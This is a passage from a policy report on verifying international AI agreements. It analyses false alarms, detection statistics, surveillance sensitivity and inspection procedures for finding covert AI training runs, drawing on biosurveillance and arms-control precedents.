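By most standards this is a very low error rate. If 600 collectors each produced one sample a day for 12 years, the laboratories tested about 2.6 million samples and raised one false alarm for about every 18,000. The true number of samples is probably lower, because the network was smaller at first. Even at this low rate, the laboratories raised about one false alarm a month. There were apparently no attacks to find, so the positive predictive value was zero.

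The extra tests didn't prevent this, likely because they shared errors. Harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia seem to have set off the system's alarms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). A close relative may pass several tests because it shares several stretches of DNA with the dangerous species. DHS officials argued that these were not false positives because the sensors had detected something real, but CDC scientists and other experts disagreed. The same argument could arise over a power monitor that flags undeclared but harmless computing, unless the case definition states in advance whether that counts as a false alarm.

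DHS adjusted BioWatch to reduce false positives, and alarms became less frequent from 2013. That could mean better tests or lower sensitivity, and it is hard to tell which. GAO found that DHS lacked reliable information about the system's ability to detect an attack, partly because nobody can release live pathogens in a city to test it. An AI network would be easier to test, because inspectors can safely run real training to check whether a monitor detects it.

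Attempts to replace BioWatch have gone badly. In April 2014, DHS cancelled an automated version meant to cut detection time from as much as 36 hours to under six, after difficulties in testing and doubts about whether it was worth the cost. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set off false alarms in the sensors considered for a later replacement, according to GAO's *Biodefense*. HSToday reports that in tests the technology detected simulated viruses in only 8 of 168 attempts. In September 2026, DHS officials were still rethinking how to detect biological agents, according to Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*.

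### Alarms from monitors that never stop

A monitor that runs day and night has many more chances to be wrong than a test that investigators apply once. Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 monitors would produce

1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 2,700 alarms a day.

If each alarm took half an hour to dismiss, the central body would need about 170 full-time staff for this alone. But the rate is based on a single alarm, so it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 15,000 alarms a day. The rate on busy chips is even less certain, because the one alarm came while the chip was idle.

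This monitor already ignores isolated flags. It examines overlapping five-second windows and raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows are flagged. If each window of legitimate activity had a 5% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least three flags in a given five windows would be about 0.12%. For a covert run that triggers a flag in 90% of windows, the same calculation gives 99%, so the rule would make a good detector much more accurate.

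However, flags are not independent. Consecutive windows in Kimpson's monitor share four of their five seconds, so one odd event can affect several windows. Flags can also cluster at particular moments. In a separate check on 850 non-overlapping windows of ordinary inference, Kimpson's detector flagged five, each the first window of its recording. Ignoring the start of every job would remove those errors, but it would also give an evader a reason to start jobs often.

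### Waiting for more evidence

A verifier can also collect evidence for hours or days before raising an alarm. A standard way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score S. After each window it calculates

S = max(0, previous S + *x*),

where *x* is positive if the window looks more like training than like innocent work, and negative if it looks less like it. The alarm goes off when S passes a level *h*.

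Suppose the detector flags 1% of five-minute windows when there is no covert run and 50% when there is one. The natural choice for *x* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A flagged window then adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 3.9 to S, and an unflagged one adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −0.7. Without a covert run, S keeps falling back to zero. During one, it rises by about 1.6 per window on average.

If the windows are independent, the average time between false alarms on one monitor is at least eʰ windows. To get no more than about one false alarm a month from 1,000 monitors, each monitor has to run for 1,000 months, or 8.6 million windows, between false alarms. That requires *h* ≈ 16. The average detection time is roughly 16 divided by the average rise per window:

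| Share of windows flagged during the covert run | Average time to detect it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes |
| 27% | 2 hours |
| 5% | 32 hours |
| 2% | 14 days |
| 1% (same as innocent work) | Never, except by chance |

When a run lasts 96 days, an average delay of 50 minutes or even two weeks is worth accepting to avoid the thousands of alarms a day in the earlier example. The table somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it assumes that the verifier has set the scores for the evader's actual disguise.

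The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* show a similar pattern with a different test, which multiplies weights together. Against one strong disguise, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. The most effective disguise worked only when training steps repeated at certain rates. For runs with about 0.9 to 1.3 steps a second, the meter flagged 1–7% of windows, which puts those runs in the lower rows of the table.

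When a covert run starts long after the meter is installed, CUSUM can respond faster than a test that multiplies the weights from every window since installation. In an innocent building, that product shrinks by about 18% per window on average (in logarithmic terms). After a quiet month, it would be so low that it would need about 39 hours to recover once a covert run began, even if every window gave the strongest evidence the test allows. CUSUM never falls below zero, so it avoids this delay. However, it keeps raising false alarms at a low, steady rate for as long as the monitor runs, whereas the product test limits the chance of ever raising one.

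Monitoring for longer removes only random errors. If an innocent customer's work looks like training every day, its score climbs just as a covert run's would. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors persist in this way. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate with five seconds of readings and 98.21% accurate with 30. With longer windows of up to two minutes, its accuracy was at most 99.0%. If the errors had been random, six times as much data should have removed most of them.

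### What happened with hospital alarms

Public health departments have used similar methods for decades. After the attacks of 2001, many US departments expanded syndromic surveillance, which counts hospital patients by symptom each day without waiting for a diagnosis. The system raises an alarm when a count is unusually high.

One widely used CDC method compares today's count with the average of seven recent days and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations higher. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.5% a day, or five or six a year for each symptom at each hospital. The rate is this high because seven days give only a rough estimate of the normal level. If health officials knew that level exactly, they would get a false alarm about once every two years. A short baseline recording would likewise increase false alarms from a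 power monitor.

Even with a perfect baseline, a seasonal wave of a common illness would raise the count without any attack, and a small outbreak may not stand out among a city's emergency visits.

Daily counts are better suited to tracking the seasonal waves themselves. CDC launched its national system, BioSense, in 2003 largely to detect bioterrorism early, and later redesigned it to follow health threats in general. A network built to find one covert run could not fall back on tracking trends.

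### How sure to be before acting

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected run is real, C the cost of acting if it is innocent, and L the cost of a miss, meaning the loss from failing to act if it is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × L. Acting is cheaper when

*p* × L > (1 − *p*) × C, which rearranges to *p* > C ÷ (C + L).

L should include only the loss that the action would prevent. A request for records prevents less than an inspection, because an evader may send false ones. The costs below are invented:

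| Action | C: cost if the run is innocent | L: loss prevented if it is real | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | $20,000 | $50 million | 0.04% |
| Inspection at home | $5 million | $800 million | 0.6% |
| International inspection | $500 million | $800 million | 38% |

If one workload in 10,000 is a covert run, a workload that no test has flagged has a 0.01% chance of being one, which is too low to justify even a request for records. A flag from the classifier raises the chance to 0.3%, which justifies the request but not an inspection. Flags from both the classifier and the meter raise it to 24% if their errors are independent, or 1.5% if a fifth of the classifier's false alarms also trigger the meter. Either figure justifies a domestic inspection but not an international one, which would need evidence about twice as strong as the two tests provide even when their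 errors are independent.

The actions need separate alarm levels because their costs differ. If the central body used the 38% level for every action, it would ignore hundreds of leads that it could check for $20,000 each. If it used the 0.04% level for every action, it would send international inspectors to investigate all 306 of the classifier's false alarms, at a total cost of $153 billion.

L is the hardest number to agree on. A government that puts the loss from a miss at ten times the table's figure would order an international inspection at 6%, so the two flags would be enough if their errors were independent. Treaty partners would do well to agree on the alarm levels before there is a suspect, because afterwards each will have a reason to argue for the figure that suits it. L also shrinks as a run nears completion, since inspectors who arrive late can prevent less, which is a reason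 not to wait for near-certainty.

### Why regulators and cloud providers choose different levels

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier scores each workload, and users can choose the minimum score that triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to catch every run, and a cloud provider to set the minimum higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

The decision rule explains why providers and regulators disagree about the alarm level. A provider compares the business it would lose by reporting with the penalty it expects for staying silent, and has no financial reason to count the harm to everyone else. A regulator that counts that harm but ignores the provider's lost business will set the level close to zero. Choosing a sensible level requires counting both the harm and the lost business, so neither the provider nor the regulator should set it alone.

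Providers could send the scores instead of a yes or no, and let the central body set a different alarm level for each action. But a score of 99% can mean only about a 1% chance of a covert run, because Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier as though training and other work were equally common. If a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in an even mix, then with one covert run in 10,000 the odds are 99 to 9,999. An official who didn't know this might order an inspection on very weak evidence. The score also reflects training of any kind, so investigators have to rule out declared runs before treating a high score as a sign of a covert one.

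### What false alarms cost

The most predictable effect of false alarms is lost staff time. CDC's 1988 guidelines warn that a low positive predictive value leads to "wild-goose chases". If each of the 306 false alarms took two working days to check, they would occupy one investigator for nearly three years. The guidelines also warn that falsely detected epidemics can cause undue public concern.

False alarms also harm innocent companies. Inspectors may see how a company arranges its chips or what it plans to train next, and that information could be worth far more than the computing time lost during the visit. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service might try to provoke an alarm to learn what inspectors find. The risk of exposing this information is one reason C is so much higher for an inspection than for a request for records.

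Between states, a false alarm can become a diplomatic dispute. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels unsuitable for a reactor. The visit settled the immediate question, but the suspicion had strained an existing nuclear agreement. A state that has been wrongly accused once may also resist the next inspection.

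False alarms also make people less willing to act on later alarms. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that BioWatch's repeated false alarms had led to tense deliberations among officials over whether to order emergency measures. In MPR News' *U.S. bioterrorism detection program is unreliable, report finds* (2015), GAO's chief scientist said that health authorities needed assurance that the system was "not crying wolf". An official who has been through several false alarms has good reason to wait for more evidence at the next one, even if it is real.

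When investigators neglect alarms, the whole network becomes less sensitive, even though no detector has changed. If two tests together flag 95% of covert runs but investigators properly check only half of the alarms, they will discover fewer than 48% of those runs. An operator could cause this deliberately by running harmless work that looks like training until inspectors stop responding, and then starting the real run. The central body could make that harder by charging operators for repeated alarms they could have avoided, and by choosing some alarms at random for a full check, however often the same site has proved innocent.

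## Combining the sources and interpreting silence

A year without a confirmed case could mean that there was no covert run, or that the network missed one. The table compares the three main sources for three kinds of evader: a cloud tenant, a company with its own data centre, and a state project. Entries marked "measured" come from experiments or real records. All other entries are judgements, including the sensitivities, which are rough guesses at the chance of detecting a run within a year.

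| | Compute reporting | Cloud signals | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Declared runs, and chips in sellers' and owners' records | Who rents many chips, and whether the work looks like training | What the run is for, and whether anyone meant to hide it |
| Sensitivity: tenant | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Sensitivity: company | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity: state | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| False alarms | Few if chip counts are accurate, many if not | About 3% of innocent readings (measured) | 55–60% of company hotline reports unsubstantiated (measured, but not for AI) |
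| Delay | Up to three months with quarterly reports | 30 seconds of readings to classify a workload (measured), then days or weeks to report it | Months for a company, over a decade for Biopreparat (measured) |
| Cost | Low for declarations, high for a chip registry | Low for billing records, high for meters | Low, apart from rewards |
| Intrusion | Moderate | Moderate for billing records, high for meters on site | Low |
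| Blind spot: tenant | It owns no chips | Providers outside the scheme | Staff who assume that someone declared the run |
| Blind spot: company | Chips bought through intermediaries | No cloud provider is involved | Small, loyal teams |
| Blind spot: state | Chips from its own factories | Foreign inspectors have no access | Staff who fear prison |

The staff figures are close to what the earlier insider model gives for 200 people who know of the run. If each person has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 40% over a 96-day run. With a 0.1% chance per person, it is about 20% over a full year.

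The zero for a state reflects a lack of access. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't reliably learn in detail what other states are computing. They judge that states can't verify each other's compliance with rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, inspectors would need to know where the data centre was. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

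### Scenario trees

Vets have to interpret silence when a country wants to show that its livestock are free of a disease but can't test every animal. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) sets out a way to do this with scenario trees. A more recent survey, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, calls this the current reference method.

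A scenario tree traces every path by which a surveillance system could detect one infected animal or person. The first branches divide the population into groups with different risks, by region or age, for example. The next branches separate infected from uninfected individuals, and the rest represent the steps needed for detection. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of detection by that path.

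Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, built a tree for polio in Australia. Doctors there are supposed to report every child with sudden limb weakness and send two stool samples for testing. About 1% of infected children aged 5 to 14 become paralysed, doctors collected adequate samples in 29% of reported cases, and the laboratory test detects about 97% of infections. Even if doctors reported every paralysed child, the chance of detecting one infected child in this age group would be

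0.01 × 0.29 × 0.97 ≈ 0.28%.

A tree for a cloud tenant might have three steps. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the tenant's provider takes part in the network, a 92% chance that its classifier flags the run, and an 80% chance that the provider reports what it finds. The product is about 52%, close to the 50% in the table. Only the 92% is based on a measurement, from Rahman and Tajdari's tests on unfamiliar disguises. A perfect classifier would raise the product to only 56%, while recruiting enough providers to raise participation to 90% would raise it to 66%. Money would therefore be better spent on recruitment than on improving the classifier.

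The same approach works for reports that depend on people noticing something. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* applies it to a livestock infection in Switzerland and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Its tree starts with an animal's first visible signs and follows the case through notification to testing. A tree for staff reports would start with an employee realising that nobody had declared the run, and end with an investigator taking the report seriously.

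### The smallest outbreak that counts

No surveillance system can rule out a single infection, so epidemiologists first choose the smallest outbreak they want to detect, which they call the design prevalence. For polio, Watkins and colleagues used one infection per 100,000 people, or about 199 across Australia, and one per million, or about 20. The system had an 8.2% chance per month of detecting the larger outbreak and a 0.9% chance for the smaller one. By the same arithmetic, its monthly chance of detecting a single infection was about one in 2,300.

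The choice usually depends on the consequences of missing an outbreak. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* uses the rule that a country keeps its disease-free status if at least 99.8% of herds are free of infection. The study tested whether surveillance could detect infection in 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds. These levels are all below the 0.2% limit, which leaves a margin before the country loses its status.

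A network for AI would have to set the number at one run and specify that run's size. A network with a 76% chance of detecting a run on 30,000 chips might have a far lower chance of detecting one on 3,900 chips. Officials who announce that they have found no covert runs should therefore also state the size of the smallest run they could probably have found.

The method also assumes that every positive result is eventually either ruled out or confirmed as a case. In the polio model, follow-up tests and an expert committee settle any doubtful result. For AI, a year would count as silent only if investigators had cleared every alarm, because an unresolved alarm might have come from a covert run.

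### How much a quiet year lowers the risk

If the three sources miss runs independently, the network misses a run only when all three do. Its sensitivity is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)(1 − S₃).

This is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 76% for the tenant and 1 − 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 24% for the state project.

Suppose investigators start the year with a 10% probability, *q*, that a covert run is under way. After a year of silence, Bayes' rule gives

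new probability = *q*(1 − S) ÷ (1 − *q*S).

Silence would lower the probability of a covert run to 0.024 ÷ 0.924, or about 2.6%, for the tenant and to 0.076 ÷ 0.976, or about 7.8%, for the state project. The network would detect 68% of the company's runs, so silence would lower the company's probability to 3.5%.

A quiet year is therefore good evidence that no tenant is hiding a run, but only weak evidence that no state is. The detection estimate for states may even be too high, because nearly all of it comes from the 20% for staff reports. If staff on a state project were as unlikely to speak out as those at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, the network would detect about 5% of runs, and silence would lower the probability of a hidden state run only from 10% to 9.5%.

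The starting probability matters too, and treaty partners are unlikely to agree on it. A government that starts with a 50% estimate that a rival state has a secret project would still have a 43% estimate after a quiet year. Officials can avoid part of this argument by publishing the network's sensitivity and letting each government apply it to its own starting estimate.

### When all the sources miss the same run

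Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another. Combining methods works well when they fail for different reasons. For example, spreading a run across many small sites makes it harder to find by inspection, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it.

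The holes line up when an evader is careful about everything. Someone who rents through a well-disguised company is probably also choosy about staff. Suppose that half of tenants who hide runs are careless and half are careful:

| | Compute reporting | Cloud signals | Staff reports | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless tenant | 35% | 80% | 70% | 96% |
| Careful tenant | 5% | 20% | 10% | 32% |
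| Average | 20% | 50% | 40% | 64% |

Each source's average is the same as before, but the network now detects 64% of runs instead of 76%, and a quiet year lowers the probability to 3.9% instead of 2.6%. About 95% of the runs it misses belong to careful tenants.

In the worst case, the weaker sources detect only runs that the best source also detects. The network is then no better than its best source, which detects 50% of tenants' runs and 20% of state projects. Silence lowers the probability of a covert run to 5.3% for tenants and 8.2% for states. The overlap between sources has little effect on the state figure because the network was already relying almost entirely on one source to detect state projects.

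Martin, Cameron and Greiner's method can allow for this kind of dependence, but someone has to estimate how strong it is, and there are no data on this for AI. A cautious planner could calculate the result twice, once assuming the sources are independent and once assuming they overlap fully, and publish the range.

### Several quiet years in a row

Each year without a detection is more evidence that no covert project exists, but a new one could start at any time. Watkins and colleagues began with an even chance that Australia was free of polio. Five years without a detection raised that probability to 96.9% for an outbreak of one per 100,000, but only to 56.5% for one per million.

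There is a limit to how much reassurance silence can provide. Let *p* be the chance that a new project starts each year. A quiet year divides the probability that there is no project by 1 − *q*S, which raises it, and the chance of a new start multiplies it by 1 − *p*, which lowers it. The two cancel when

1 − *q*S = 1 − *p*, which gives *q* = *p* ÷ S.

So the probability of a covert project at the start of each year settles at *p* ÷ S. A year without a detection lowers it slightly, to *p*(1 − S) ÷ (S(1 − *p*)). For polio at one per 100,000, with a monthly risk of introduction of 0.28% and a monthly sensitivity of 8.4%, there is still about a 3% chance that the infection is present, however long the silence lasts.

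The next table starts from 10% and uses an invented value of 2% for *p*. It assumes that the sources are independent and that a project continues until someone detects it.

| Quiet years | Tenant | State project | State project, if no new one could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Limit | 0.64% | 6.5% | 0% |

Four more quiet years lower the state figure by less than one percentage point if new projects can start, and by about five points if they can't. This is a reason to track chips even if tracking never catches anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only when an agreement began. Later silence would be much stronger evidence against a secret project, because a new one would have no source of chips.

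If sensitivity is very low, the probability that a covert project exists can rise during years of silence. With a network that detects only 5% of state projects a year, it would climb from 10% towards 39%, because new projects would start faster than they could be ruled out by years without a detection. Similarly, in the polio model for an outbreak of one per million, the probability that Australia was free of polio fell from 50% to 25% over 20 years without a case, at the pessimistic end of the model's estimates.

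The table is optimistic in two ways. First, a tenant's run may last only 96 days, after which power meters have nothing left to detect, although the bills and the staff's memories remain. Second, quiet years are not independent. In the example with careful and careless tenants, most projects that survive the first year undetected belong to careful tenants, so the chance of detecting a surviving project in the second year is only about 35%.

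### Measuring performance without known cases

All these results depend on sensitivities that nobody has measured for a whole network, and there may be no known covert runs to measure them on. There are at least three ways around this.

**Planted exercises.** The central body can secretly arrange a suspicious event and see who reports it. Wasil and colleagues call for red-team exercises, in which people look for ways to evade a verification system so that its designers can fix the weaknesses. Scher suggests sting operations against chip owners willing to sell or rent to covert projects. Either approach could cheaply test a single step of a scenario tree. For instance, testers posing as a company with hidden owners could try to order 5,000 chips from each of 20 sellers.

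If ten of the 20 sellers reported the order, the estimated chance of a report would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. After 100 orders with the same reporting rate, the interval would narrow to 40–60%. A full test of the cloud signals would cost more, since renting 30,000 chips for three days at $2 per chip-hour comes to about $4.3 million.

Exercises are least useful for the cases that matter most. A government can test its search methods by hiding a cluster on its own territory, but it can't plant one inside a rival's secret programme. Testing whether staff would report a covert run would mean deceiving them, and a manager who didn't know about the exercise could retaliate against anyone who reported the fake run. Sentinels who learn that most suspicious orders are tests may also stop taking them seriously.

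**Audits of quiet sites.** Inspectors can visit a random sample of sites that have raised no alarm. If they visit 150 of 3,000 such sites and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the sites are involved in covert training. But 2% would be 60 sites, so random audits can't rule out a covert run.

Investigators can estimate how often the network misses smaller, more common violations. Suppose sentinels report 30 undeclared clusters in a year, and inspectors find two more at 150 of the 3,000 quiet sites. Scaling up to all 3,000 suggests that the network missed about 40, so its sensitivity is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. Because the estimate depends on just two discoveries, the true figure could plausibly be from 17% to 86%. To apply it to large training runs, investigators would also have to assume that the network misses them at a similar rate, which may not be true.

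Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate how many cases their records have missed, based on the overlap between two sources.

Suppose cloud providers report 24 undeclared clusters, staff report 15, and nine appear on both lists. The providers caught nine of the 15 clusters that staff reported, which suggests that they catch 60% of all clusters. If 24 is 60% of the total, there are

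24 × 15 ÷ 9 = 40 clusters.

The two lists together contain 30 different clusters, so about ten are missing from both.

This assumes the lists are independent. If both sources catch the same careless evaders, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the earlier example of careful and careless tenants, cloud signals and staff reports would together detect about 61 of 100 runs. The overlap method would put the total at 69, so investigators would believe they had missed eight when they had missed 39. Providers and staff must also report separately, since a staff tip that prompts a provider to look would inflate the overlap.

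Chip smuggling is the closest real case in which researchers have estimated how much a partial record misses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, mostly from indictments and news investigations, that smugglers had taken nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, the public record covers less than half of the smuggled chips, and the remaining 360,000 would be enough for 12 clusters of 30,000. At the low end of the interval, the record is almost complete. A network that relied on chip records would have similar uncertainty about what those records left out.

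### Signs that a network is decaying

A network that has stopped working also reports nothing. Polio surveillance can check for this because other conditions paralyse about one child in 100,000 each year. WHO expects a working system to report at least that many cases of paralysis, even where there is no polio. A country that reports fewer is probably missing cases.

Australia almost met this target in 2000–2005, with 0.98 reports per 100,000 children. But WHO also asks for adequate stool samples from 80% of cases, and Australian doctors collected them from only 29%. The Northern Territory had Australia's highest reporting rate, at more than twice the target, yet none of its seven cases had adequate samples. Watkins and colleagues estimate that the territory's surveillance was about 9% as sensitive as it would have been if it had met both targets. Meeting both nationally would have raised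 the monthly chance of detecting the larger outbreak from 8.2% to 23.8%.

The long absence of polio was part of the problem, since doctors had little reason to suspect it when they saw a paralysed child. They could often diagnose something else quickly and saw no need for the samples. A large campaign in 1998 to improve reporting had little lasting effect. Staff at a cloud provider that has never had a covert tenant might similarly lose interest.

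An AI network would have its own steady flow of innocent cases, such as large inference customers and cryptocurrency mines. If sentinels normally report 20 of these a quarter, random variation would produce ten or fewer only about 1% of the time. A quarter that low would be a reason to phone the sentinels. Requiring each one to report monthly, even when it has seen nothing, would also show which had stopped looking.

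Other warning signs would come from the central body's own records:

- sentinels detect fewer planted exercises than they did the year before;
- investigators take longer to close alarms, or close more of them without visiting the site;
- a sentinel's contact person leaves and nobody replaces them;
- audits of quiet sites find more violations while the number of reports stays the same.

Sensitivity can also fall even if each sentinel performs as well as before. More efficient chips and training methods reduce the size of the site needed to train a given model, and automation reduces the number of people who know about it. The central body would therefore have to recalculate its scenario trees at least once a year. A sensitivity estimate of 76% from three years earlier could make the latest quiet year look far more reassuring than it was.

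## Checking an alarm and limiting what is collected

An alarm is most useful if investigators can confirm it before the suspected run ends. They also have to avoid collecting so much about innocent computing that companies and states refuse to take part. No regulator appears to have a procedure for this, so the steps and times below are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | New information opened | Evidence needed to go further | Time |
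|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a data error | The central body's analysts | None | The meter works, and nobody has counted an account twice | 1 day |
| Compare with declarations | The same analysts | Registers of declared runs and chips | No declared run explains the alarm | 1 day |
| Ask the operator | The national regulator | The operator's explanation and a few supporting documents | No reply, or a reply that other records contradict | 3 days |
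| Audit records | Independent auditors | Bills, job logs and chip serial numbers | Enough unexplained chip-hours to pass the limit, or missing logs | 10 days |
| Inspect | Inspectors | The site, its machines and its staff | None: this step ends in a finding | 9 days |

Many alarms should clear when compared with declarations, because the classifiers also flag declared runs. The alarm levels discussed earlier determine how likely a covert run must be before auditors or inspectors get involved.

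Asking the operator about an alarm is risky because a guilty operator can stop the run and wipe its logs. Investigators should secure a copy of the records before they ask. If the suspect is a cloud tenant, the provider can hand over its records without telling the tenant. If the suspect is the operator, investigators should ask only when the auditors arrive.

### A 96-day run against the clock

Suppose a sentinel's report reaches the central body two days after training starts. The five steps take another 24 days, so the finding comes on day 26, when the run is 27% complete. The next table shows the effect of changing one delay at a time.

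| Change | Day of the finding | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 27% |
| The operator gets 30 days to answer instead of 3 | 53 | 55% |
| The audit takes 60 days instead of 10 | 76 | 79% |
| A court case delays the inspection by 60 days | 86 | 90% |
| The report arrives after 91 days, at the end of a quarter | 115 | The run is over |

Quarterly reporting can delay detection until it is too late to stop the run, however quickly everyone acts afterwards. If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers and finishes in 48 days, any one of these delays is enough to let the run finish.

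If the operator gives no adequate answer by day 7, the regulator could reduce the damage by ordering it to pause the job. The run would then stop at 7%, even if the audit took months. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 idle chips cost about $1.4 million a day, so an innocent customer would be owed about $27 million for the remaining 19 days.

### How WHO checks rumours with governments

WHO checks reports like this every day. Its analysts compare a possible signal with other reports and past trends, then discard it, watch it for up to two weeks or ask for confirmation (Hamblion, Saad et al., *Global public health intelligence*, 2023). WHO also has staff in 147 countries and territories, who can make their own inquiries while they wait for a government to answer.

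Between July 2023 and March 2024, WHO's office for the Americas screened about 1.64 million articles and identified 1,590 possible signals, but asked governments about only 22 of them, according to PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024). Governments answered 19 of these requests, and the three unanswered ones had all gone to Venezuela.

The International Health Regulations require governments to send an initial reply to a request within 24 hours. Governments in WHO's Western Pacific region met that deadline for eight of 13 requests between 2006 and 2017, according to *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*. A three-day deadline for an AI operator is therefore demanding but realistic, at least for a first answer.

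The full answer can take longer, especially when the alarm is false. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports on 40 rumours of bird flu that reached the same regional office in early 2004. Nine were true. Officials took 2.7 days on average to confirm a true rumour, and never more than five, but 9.3 days on average to disprove a false one, and up to 26. Any rumour still open after a week was therefore false. For AI the pattern could reverse, because a guilty operator has a strong reason to stall.

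Checking an alarm does not always settle it. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) examined 69 events that WHO had followed up but left off its outbreak list, and seven of those inquiries had ended inconclusively. WHO can respond to an outbreak without official notification, but *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that false rumours can bring unwarranted sanctions on countries with weak surveillance. The operator of a small data centre with poor records might similarly struggle to prove its innocence.

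### Nuclear inspectors beyond declared sites

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked material that states had declared. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had done part of its secret nuclear weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. Some of that work took place in buildings they had no right to enter.

The agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 closed much of this gap for states that accept it. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to visit certain other places to resolve a question. The agency must let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. An AI agreement could copy that exception, so that inspectors could visit without first questioning an operator they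 expected to destroy evidence.

Nuclear evidence can sometimes survive a long delay. In 2003 inspectors spent months negotiating access to the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, and Iran renovated the building before they could take samples. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. AI training leaves no comparable residue, because an operator can erase the logs and put the chips to innocent use within hours. A similar delay could therefore ruin an AI inspection unless somebody else already held a copy of the records.

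### A right of inspection that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, whether or not that state has declared it. Under the treaty text (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location. It must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can stay for up to 84 hours. With the minimum notice, the process takes at most eight and a half days from notification to the end of the inspection.

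Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the state must also start recording the vehicles that leave the site. But staff and their private cars are exempt from inspection on the way out. That makes sense for tonnes of chemicals, but a finished model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive in a coat pocket. Staff could also send it over a network. An AI treaty would need a shorter delay before access, along with sealed meters and copies of logs made before the inspectors landed.

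As of June 2026, no government had used its right to request a challenge inspection, according to Scher. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty without requesting an inspection. A government that requests one may have to expose its intelligence sources and may face an inspection in return.

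The clearest case is Syria, where 2014 brought new reports of chemical attacks and doubts about whether the country had declared all its weapons. As Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, member states seem to have feared that a formal challenge was politically risky and that a botched one would damage the challenge mechanism. Instead of a formal challenge, the treaty organisation set up two investigations with the Syrian government's consent. These depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could accuse them of bias because member states had never negotiated their terms.

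Even unused, the right may have deterred violations that nobody knows about. But a joint investigation with the United Nations concluded that Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined the treaty, so the right didn't stop them. Tucker reports a concern that the right will lose its credibility as a deterrent if it goes unused for long enough.

This suggests that an AI treaty shouldn't rely on one government being willing to accuse another. The treaty could require the central body to inspect whenever the evidence passes a threshold agreed in advance. The body could also make a fixed number of random visits each year, so that being inspected wouldn't imply an accusation. States might be less willing to join on these terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a compromise worth copying, in which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12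 hours to stop it.

Inspectors also need money and practice. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the chemical weapons organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because of unpaid American contributions. Several countries have held trial challenge inspections, but Tucker notes that these involved teams of only about ten people, and a large site could need many more.

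### The case for watching everyone

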